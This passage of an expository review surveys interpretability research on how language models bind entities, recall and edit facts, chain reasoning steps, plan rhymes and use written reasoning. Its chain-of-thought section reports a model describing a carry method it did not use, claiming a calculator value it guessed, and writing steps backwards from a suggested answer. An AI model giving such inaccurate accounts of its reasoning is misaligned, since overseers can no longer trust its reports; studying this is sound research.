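If this is right, researchers should be able to swap the pairs without changing the names. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activation at France and subtracted it from the one at Thailand, then did the same for the people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still answered according to the original text.

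| Binding vectors swapped | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

If the intervention had merely confused the model, it would have guessed and been right about 50% of the time. Accuracy near zero means it consistently chose the other country's capital. It is also hard to explain as damage why accuracy recovers when both sets are swapped, because two kinds of damage wouldn't cancel out.

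Binding vectors from one task can work in another. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the capitals task's binding vectors with vectors from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with vectors from questions about coloured shapes and 47% with vectors from a task about biographies, compared with 88% with the task's own vectors and 33% for guessing. The interventions worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model binds information by a different mechanism.

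They then changed the position information attached to the activations to make the two people appear to have traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't pair people with countries by their current positions. But a binding vector may still record which pair came first, since the model creates it while reading the pairs in order.

### Looking back to what a character knows

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models do use this order. It tests models on short stories about two characters, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to report what a character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character neither filled it nor saw it being filled. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of the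 questions correctly, and 92% when the stories also specified who could see whom. Many smaller models did much worse.

Prakash and colleagues call the central mechanism a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored next to information that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, is carried to a later token, where it forms an attention query that matches the address. An attention head can then retrieve the information stored next to the address.

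The model uses two lookbacks in a row to answer a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. It has already marked Carla as the second character, the cup as the second object and "coffee" as the second drink, and has copied the first two marks to the token "coffee". When it processes the question, it brings the marks for Carla and the cup to the last token. In the first lookback, these marks match the copies at "coffee", so the model retrieves the mark "second drink". In the second lookback, it uses that mark as a pointer to retrieve the word "coffee".

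The researchers tested this with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories with the same question and copied the last token's residual stream from the second run into the first. In layers 34 to 52, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The hypothesis predicts this, because the copied vector should mean "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. From layer 56 on, the answer became "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the vector contained the word itself.

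Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". To change whether Bob knew about the coffee, the researchers patched in activations from a story that differed in who could observe whom. Patching only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. This would be expected if one place holds an address and the other holds a pointer that has to match it. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, but they suspect it is the mark of the character being observed.

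These results are precise but cover a narrow set of prompts. The stories follow fixed templates, the experiments use only cases that the model answers correctly, and the model has to distinguish only two places, "first" and "second".

### Where position stops being enough

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In two of the models they ran ten tasks, such as tracking who plays which instrument or which object is in which box. They designed pairs of prompts for which different lookup methods would give different answers after a swap. Take these two lists of what people love:

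| Place in the list | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from prompt B into prompt A, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the copied vector holds a position, in this case second place, the model should output "jam". Earlier studies had proposed this positional mechanism. If the vector holds the name in the question, the model should look up Ann in prompt A and output "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism. If the vector holds a direct pointer to the answer, which they call the reflexive mechanism, the model should find "pie" in prompt A and output it.

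With 20 groups, position determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from places close to the predicted one, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and had more influence in the middle. Earlier studies with two or three groups could easily miss this, since such short lists have little or no middle.

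The balance also depends on what the question asks for. Attention only reads earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" it can carry "Tim" forward to "tea" but not the reverse. This lets the model later search for the drink marked with Tim's name. For "Who loves tea?", models rely more on the reflexive mechanism, in which "tea" stores a pointer back to "Tim".

A direct pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself. To tell them apart, the researchers replaced "pie" in prompt B with "cod", which doesn't occur in prompt A. When they copied the vector at the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector contained a pointer to a word that was missing from prompt A. When they copied it one layer later, the model answered "cod", because it had by then retrieved the word.

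They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item at place i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

The letters p, l and r stand for the places indicated by position, name and pointer. N is a bell curve around p whose width σ depends on p, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights for name and pointer also vary with the place. For Gemma-2-2B on the music task, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. But the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, so the 0.95 doesn't measure how well it predicts a single answer.

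In an ordinary question, all three mechanisms point to the same item, so imprecise information about position need not cause an error. But when the researchers lengthened the text by spreading 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, position became almost useless for finding items in the first half of the list, except those in the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. They suggest this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

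### Recalling a fact from training

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the answer is not in the prompt, so the model has to get "Seattle" from its parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where it does so with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", and then restored activations from the normal run. The tracing effect is

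p("Seattle" | noisy subject, activation restored) − p("Seattle" | noisy subject).

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so the method gives only a rough location. Meng and colleagues found that the decisive MLPs were, on average, in early and middle layers at the subject's last token.

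Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe how such activity could lead to an answer. In the first step, enrichment, the model adds attributes of the Space Needle to the residual stream at the subject's tokens. Attention in later layers then extracts the requested attribute. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, extraction succeeded up to 50% less often. This supports the account, but it also suggests that many extractions don't depend on the removed enrichment.

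They also checked whether attention merely passes on an answer that already stands out in the subject's vector. When the attention output ranked the right attribute first among all tokens, that attribute's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5. So attention does much of the selecting, although a few very low-ranked attributes could account for a large part of that average.

### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

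Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's output matrix W as a memory that converts a key into a value. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and v is a value that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The simplest edit of this kind is

W_new = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

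Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, and any key perpendicular to k gives the same result as before. Keys for similar subjects are not perpendicular to k, so ROME also accounts for the distribution of other subjects' keys.

Ordinary fine-tuning changed every requested fact in GPT-J, but nearly 90% of the model's answers about similar subjects were then wrong. ROME's edits also worked on rephrased prompts and were much less likely to spread to other subjects. They worked best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the model stores its facts there.

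Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers where tracing finds a large effect, as they should if the model stores the fact there. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Edits in layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene, worked even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere.

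The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the case against tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship between tracing effect and edit success with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

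They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. Success on this task did depend on the tracing effect, but it depended far more on the choice of layer.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the original fact in the edited layer, because the edit may add a signal strong enough to override the original fact while it remains stored elsewhere. Causal tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry the fact on a normal run.

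Later editing methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, still build on the finding that early and middle MLPs recall facts about the subject, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). The researchers traced their own two-layer model, found larger effects in the first MLP, and edited that one. Given Hase and colleagues' results, it is safer to choose where to edit by trying different places and comparing the outcomes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) took this approach with Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, by applying ROME to three kinds of weight matrix across its layers.

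## Can a model take several steps, or plan ahead, before it writes a word?

Recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle takes one lookup. Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to take two, because the model has to find Texas before it can look up the capital. To produce "Austin" as the next word, the model has to do both lookups in one forward pass.

The number of layers limits how long such a chain can be. If a model works out "Texas" in layer 20, only later layers can use the result, and a component in layer 10 that stores state capitals has already run. Moving on to the next token doesn't help, because attention in layer 10 can read only what earlier positions had computed before layer 10. A model that takes one step per layer therefore can't take more dependent steps than it has layers, unless it writes out an intermediate result and reads it back.

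### Shortcuts for long chains

Some chains need fewer layers than they have steps. Suppose a text reports 16 times whether somebody flipped a light switch, and the model has to say whether the light is on. It could update the light's state 16 times in a row. But it could also combine neighbouring reports first, since two flips cancel out. That turns 16 updates into 8, then 4, 2 and 1, so four rounds are enough. This works whenever the updates are associative, meaning that

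(a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c),

where ∘ combines two updates into one. T updates then take about log₂ T rounds. For the light there is an even shorter route, which is to count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd. The number of rounds then doesn't depend on the length of the text.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that shortcuts of this kind are widespread for finite state automata, and that for some automata the number of layers needed doesn't grow with the input's length. Transformers also learn these shortcuts through ordinary training. A trained transformer may therefore follow a long sequence of events without representing most of the intermediate states that a person would go through.

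How hard a sequence of updates is to track depends on how the updates interact. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into classes. In the easiest class, each value is written once and never changes. In the next, updates can overwrite a value, as in "the box now holds a pen". Flipping a switch is harder because the result depends on the previous state. The largest class allows any updates to a finite number of states and includes shuffles of five cards.

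### Following a sequence of swaps

Shuffles are a useful test because a model can't get the final order from the last few moves alone. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes two algorithms for this task. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles, as in the example of the light. The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which takes a constant number of layers. It then works out the remaining information much as the associative algorithm does.

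Three cards start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. After an even number of swaps, the order can only be ABC, BCA or CAB. Parity alone therefore reduces the six possible orders to three, and the second stage has to choose among those.

Activation patching from a clean sequence into a corrupted one can distinguish the algorithms. Under the parity-associative algorithm, if both sequences have the same parity, patching has to restore only the remaining information, and the results look as they would for the associative algorithm. If the parities differ, patching has to restore the parity as well. Averaged over both kinds of pairs, the results should show one region where patching restores half of the accuracy and another where it restores all of it.

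The algorithms should also fail differently on sequences that are too long for them. With three cards, a model that had computed only the parity could guess the order of the cards correctly one time in three, compared with one in six by chance. Its accuracy would look like partial success at tracking the cards, though it had not tracked any of them.

### Searching backwards from the goal

A small transformer trained to find paths through trees comes closer to taking one step per layer. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024), the model first gathers both ends of each edge at one token position. It then starts at the goal and moves up the tree by one level per layer. Moving up is easier than moving down because every node has only one parent, so the model never has to choose a branch.

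With L layers, the model can climb L − 1 edges, or five edges with six layers. For longer paths, it climbs from several nodes in parallel, finding several stretches of the path at once. If that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that checks whether the next nodes are dead ends. The evidence includes interventions as well as correlations. Eberle and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 on a similar task and got a negative result for two forward search methods, but they didn't test for backward chaining, so their result doesn't rule out that Llama-3.1 uses it.

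*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many such steps models can learn without help. The task uses graphs in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node. The model is given the edges and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on that branch. Since all the branches look alike, it can beat guessing only by tracing the connection between the target and the centre. Training rewards only the final answer, and each model trains on problems of a single depth.

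An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to solve problems that need up to three steps. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with written reasoning switched off. These figures are on the high side, because a model passed at a given number of steps if it did significantly better than chance with any one number of branches.

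This ceiling seems to exist because the procedure is hard to discover, since training gives no useful signal until the whole chain works. The number of layers doesn't explain it. Extra layers did not help the small transformer, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models learned at least 15 steps when training mixed easy and hard problems. Large models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. When the fine-tuned models failed at greater depths, they mostly named a node on the correct branch but not the first one, as if they had traced the path only part of the way back.

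### Recalling two facts in one pass

For ordinary facts, the clearest example of two steps is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed an attribution graph for this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both sets of features then promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

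To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. They then took "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and substituted them for the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and a stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states sometimes took a stronger intervention.

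Even a model that knows both facts may fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found that models identify John Lennon in early layers and start retrieving his spouse only in later ones. The remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for that second step. This fits the evidence that models recall facts about a subject mainly in early and middle MLPs. If the MLPs that connect Lennon with Yoko Ono come before the layer that identifies Lennon, the model can answer a direct question about his wife but can't complete the longer prompt.

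Anthropic researchers tested intermediate steps on a larger set of prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (the company published a summary, *A global workspace in language models*, on 6 July 2026). They used the Jacobian lens, which gives each token a direction in each layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

The same directions can exchange one concept for another. Let the columns of V be the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let c contain the amounts of each in the activation h. The new activation is

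h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two amounts and the rest of h stays the same. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, such swaps made the predicted new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap could work without a second step. The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence that the model takes two steps in sequence. But Sonnet 4.5 answered almost all of these prompts correctly before any intervention, so the experiment can't show how often models fail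 in the way Biran and colleagues describe.

Opus 4.5 can do at least three steps of arithmetic. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that these numbers affected the answer at the depths where they appeared.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In those examples, the model needs the intermediate result for the next word. Rhyming raises the question of whether it also prepares words further ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model improvised, writing most of the second line freely and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

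The attribution graph for the carrot poem contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. These features influenced the final word, and the "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected an unrelated word, "green", the line's structure changed as well as its ending. In this poem, this intervention worked only at the line break.

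In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some planned words.

The experiment shows a modest kind of planning. The model picks a word several tokens ahead and chooses words that lead up to it. It has more than one candidate for that word, but there is no sign that it works out several complete lines and compares them.

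A newer model behaves similarly. In the 2026 study, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Results from open models are mixed, partly because researchers mean different things by planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if a representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). If a model already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", that could be forward planning. It would not be backward planning, because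 the model would write "is" no matter which city came next.

In the first test, Qwen3 models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an" where it was needed, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying these features by five corrected many failures. But this test requires the model to anticipate only one word beyond the next.

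On couplets, the same models planned forward but showed little backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the lines written under this intervention did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. The circuits suggest that the models mostly write the second line without a target rhyme and, near its end, attend back to the first line for the sound to rhyme with.

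Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model predict that word again. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

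The different tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which could hide a small advantage of one line over another. Maar and colleagues did not push the model at that point, but it might pass their test by preparing only a few words, such as "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen also found some features that prepared such short phrases. Short-range preparation therefore seems common, but there is much less evidence that open models plan a whole line.

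Interventions at the last word of the first line, which worked in all 23 models, have another problem. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its activation may only change which sound the model retrieves when it later attends to that word. An effect at the line break is more informative because a line break has no sound of its own.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each family. But when they replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of lines at the best layer. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so these models evidently did not use the rhyme information at the line break.

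In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only this path produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The results concern a rhyme sound rather than a particular planned word. Maar and colleagues found clear effects at the line break in this model and in Gemma 2 9B, but not in the other models they tested.

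Claude's mechanism doesn't seem to replicate in smaller models. Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign that it had planned this ending. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, initially reported a replication in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He issued a correction in July 2026, explaining that his interventions worked at the final token of the prompt and that the line break had no causal effect. Changing the rhyme by intervening immediately before the rhyming word doesn't show that the model planned it.

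### How later layers get intermediate results

Once a model has worked out "Texas", its other components need to be able to use that result. They might each need a different version, or they might share one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues for a shared version, by analogy with global workspace theory in neuroscience, the theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many specialised processes at once.

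The researchers defined a candidate for this workspace, the J-space, as everything that a small number of Jacobian lens directions, usually up to 25, can represent together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. If the J-space works as a shared format, a single swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

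In a more demanding test, the researchers found representations without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept. They then split each average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response. The intermediate results in these prompts therefore seem to reach later steps mostly through the J-space.

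Many other computations don't depend on it. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Sonnet 4.5 can evidently use a character count for routine formatting without putting it in the J-space, and puts it there when a question requires it. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has used, a task that Gurnee and colleagues had studied before. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines in about the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and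 the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. These experiments don't show how the model counts the characters.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and find answers in a given text almost as well as before.

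"Workspace" is an interpretation of these results. The lens may not capture everything the model shares between components. It has directions only for single-token concepts. The poor results for numbers could mean that the model calculates outside the J-space, or that the lens directions don't match how the model represents small numbers.

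## Does a model's written reasoning show the computation behind its answer?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a chain of thought before answering. On hard maths problems, the chain can run to thousands of tokens, each produced by its own forward pass, so an explanation of a single pass covers only a small part of how the model reaches its answer.

The written reasoning may contain part of the algorithm, because early layers can use a result from a late layer only if the model writes it down.

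Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to test whether it influences the answer, but they have to look inside the model to find out whether it describes the computation. The two tests can give different results, because a model might write "carry the 1" without representing a carry internally and still need those words to get the next digit right.

### What written steps make possible

Suppose a model has to track the order of some cards through 100 swaps. If it writes down the new order after each swap, each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the last order it wrote, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits how many swaps it can track.

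*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Intuitively, the model can write the result of one operation at a time and look up earlier results as needed. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy at working out the result of several shuffles in a row, especially in models with few layers.

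*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that, for an input of n tokens, about log n reasoning steps add little power, while a number of steps proportional to n adds more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps versus about a thousand. These theorems show what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, but they don't show that training finds those parameters.

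Extra tokens alone do not have the same effect as written reasoning steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains that meaningless filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. It cites an experiment in which a model performed worse when its written steps were replaced with dots. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when trained to write out its steps, but 5.2% when trained to answer directly.

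### Explanations that don't match the computation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone. Those features compute the answer's approximate size and its last digit in parallel, without a carry.

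The reply was partly right, because the graph includes a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way. The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer, and the example doesn't show how much a model relies on steps it writes beforehand.

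They also examined three worked answers in which the steps came first:

| Calculation | What the model wrote | What the graph suggests |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | a worked calculation | it computed the square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | a value supposedly from a calculator | it guessed, and it had no calculator |
| cos(23423), with 4 suggested as the final answer | a value of 0.8, which it would then multiply by 5 | it divided 4 by 5 to get the value it needed |

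Interventions supported the third explanation. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model consistently wrote steps that led to it. In the square-root problem, it still found that the root of 64 was 8, whatever the prompt suggested.

The evidence that the model guessed is weaker, because the graph may have missed a calculation. The graphs also can't show why the model used the suggested answer, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. The researchers chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, so detecting invented reasoning is harder in ordinary use than in these examples.

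The third case also shows that a written step can affect a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. The model had derived the 0.8 from its final answer, but its next step was to multiply 0.8 by 5, so changing the 0.8 might well have changed that answer.

### Knowing the answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They cut the chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. They used a probe that read the activations up to that point, a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

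On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To compare the datasets, Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so a considerable mismatch remained even on the hard questions.

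Some researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 did this less than larger ones on the same MMLU questions, presumably because the questions were harder for the smaller models.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. In one example, a probe gave about 90% confidence to an answer about Python 2, but the model then identified the question as being about Python 3 and corrected its answer. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance here, and the successful ones combined activations from the whole text so far, perhaps in a way that the model doesn't. Answers that the model is forced to give early are better evidence because they come from the model, although they show only what it would choose if it had to stop.

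Such corrections seem uncommon on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. Most of the text they cut evidently made little difference to the answer.

They also argue that backtracking and sudden realisations reflect real uncertainty, and say in their summary that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's predictions. But for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, such moments made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others, a smaller gap than "almost exclusively" suggests. The timing also varied. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before one.

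### Which sentences change the answer?

Forcing a model to answer early can hide the importance of a sentence that starts a long calculation, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model continue reasoning. They tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem.

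For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. They then compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they differ more. The condition on T matters because a model often rewords the same idea. In an invented example with two possible answers, keeping S leads to the right one 80% of the time. Of the replacements, 80% restate S and also lead to the right answer 80% of the time, while the other 20% say something different and lead to it only 30% of the time. Comparing S with all the replacements gives an importance of about 0.03, but comparing it with only those that differ in meaning gives about 0.58.

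Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Forcing immediate answers instead gave calculations the largest effect. Both results make sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. A model that loses one line of arithmetic can write it again, so low influence doesn't mean the arithmetic was unnecessary.

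In one problem, the model had to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first calculated 20 bits, from five digits of four bits each, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gave 419,430 and the correct answer of 19 bits. Its chance of answering correctly rose sharply at that sentence, long before it had done the conversion.

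Bogdan and colleagues also looked for signs of this structure inside the model. Some attention heads in later layers concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. In a separate experiment, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions in each later sentence changed. These changes correlated modestly with the resampling results (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences close together). Blocking attention also puts the model in an unnatural state, and how much the heads attend to a sentence depends partly on where it appears in the text. The resampling results are good evidence about which sentences influence the answer, but the account of how the model processes those sentences is still tentative.

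### When the text contains a mistake

Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by inserting a mistake into it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought in which Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the change |
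|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
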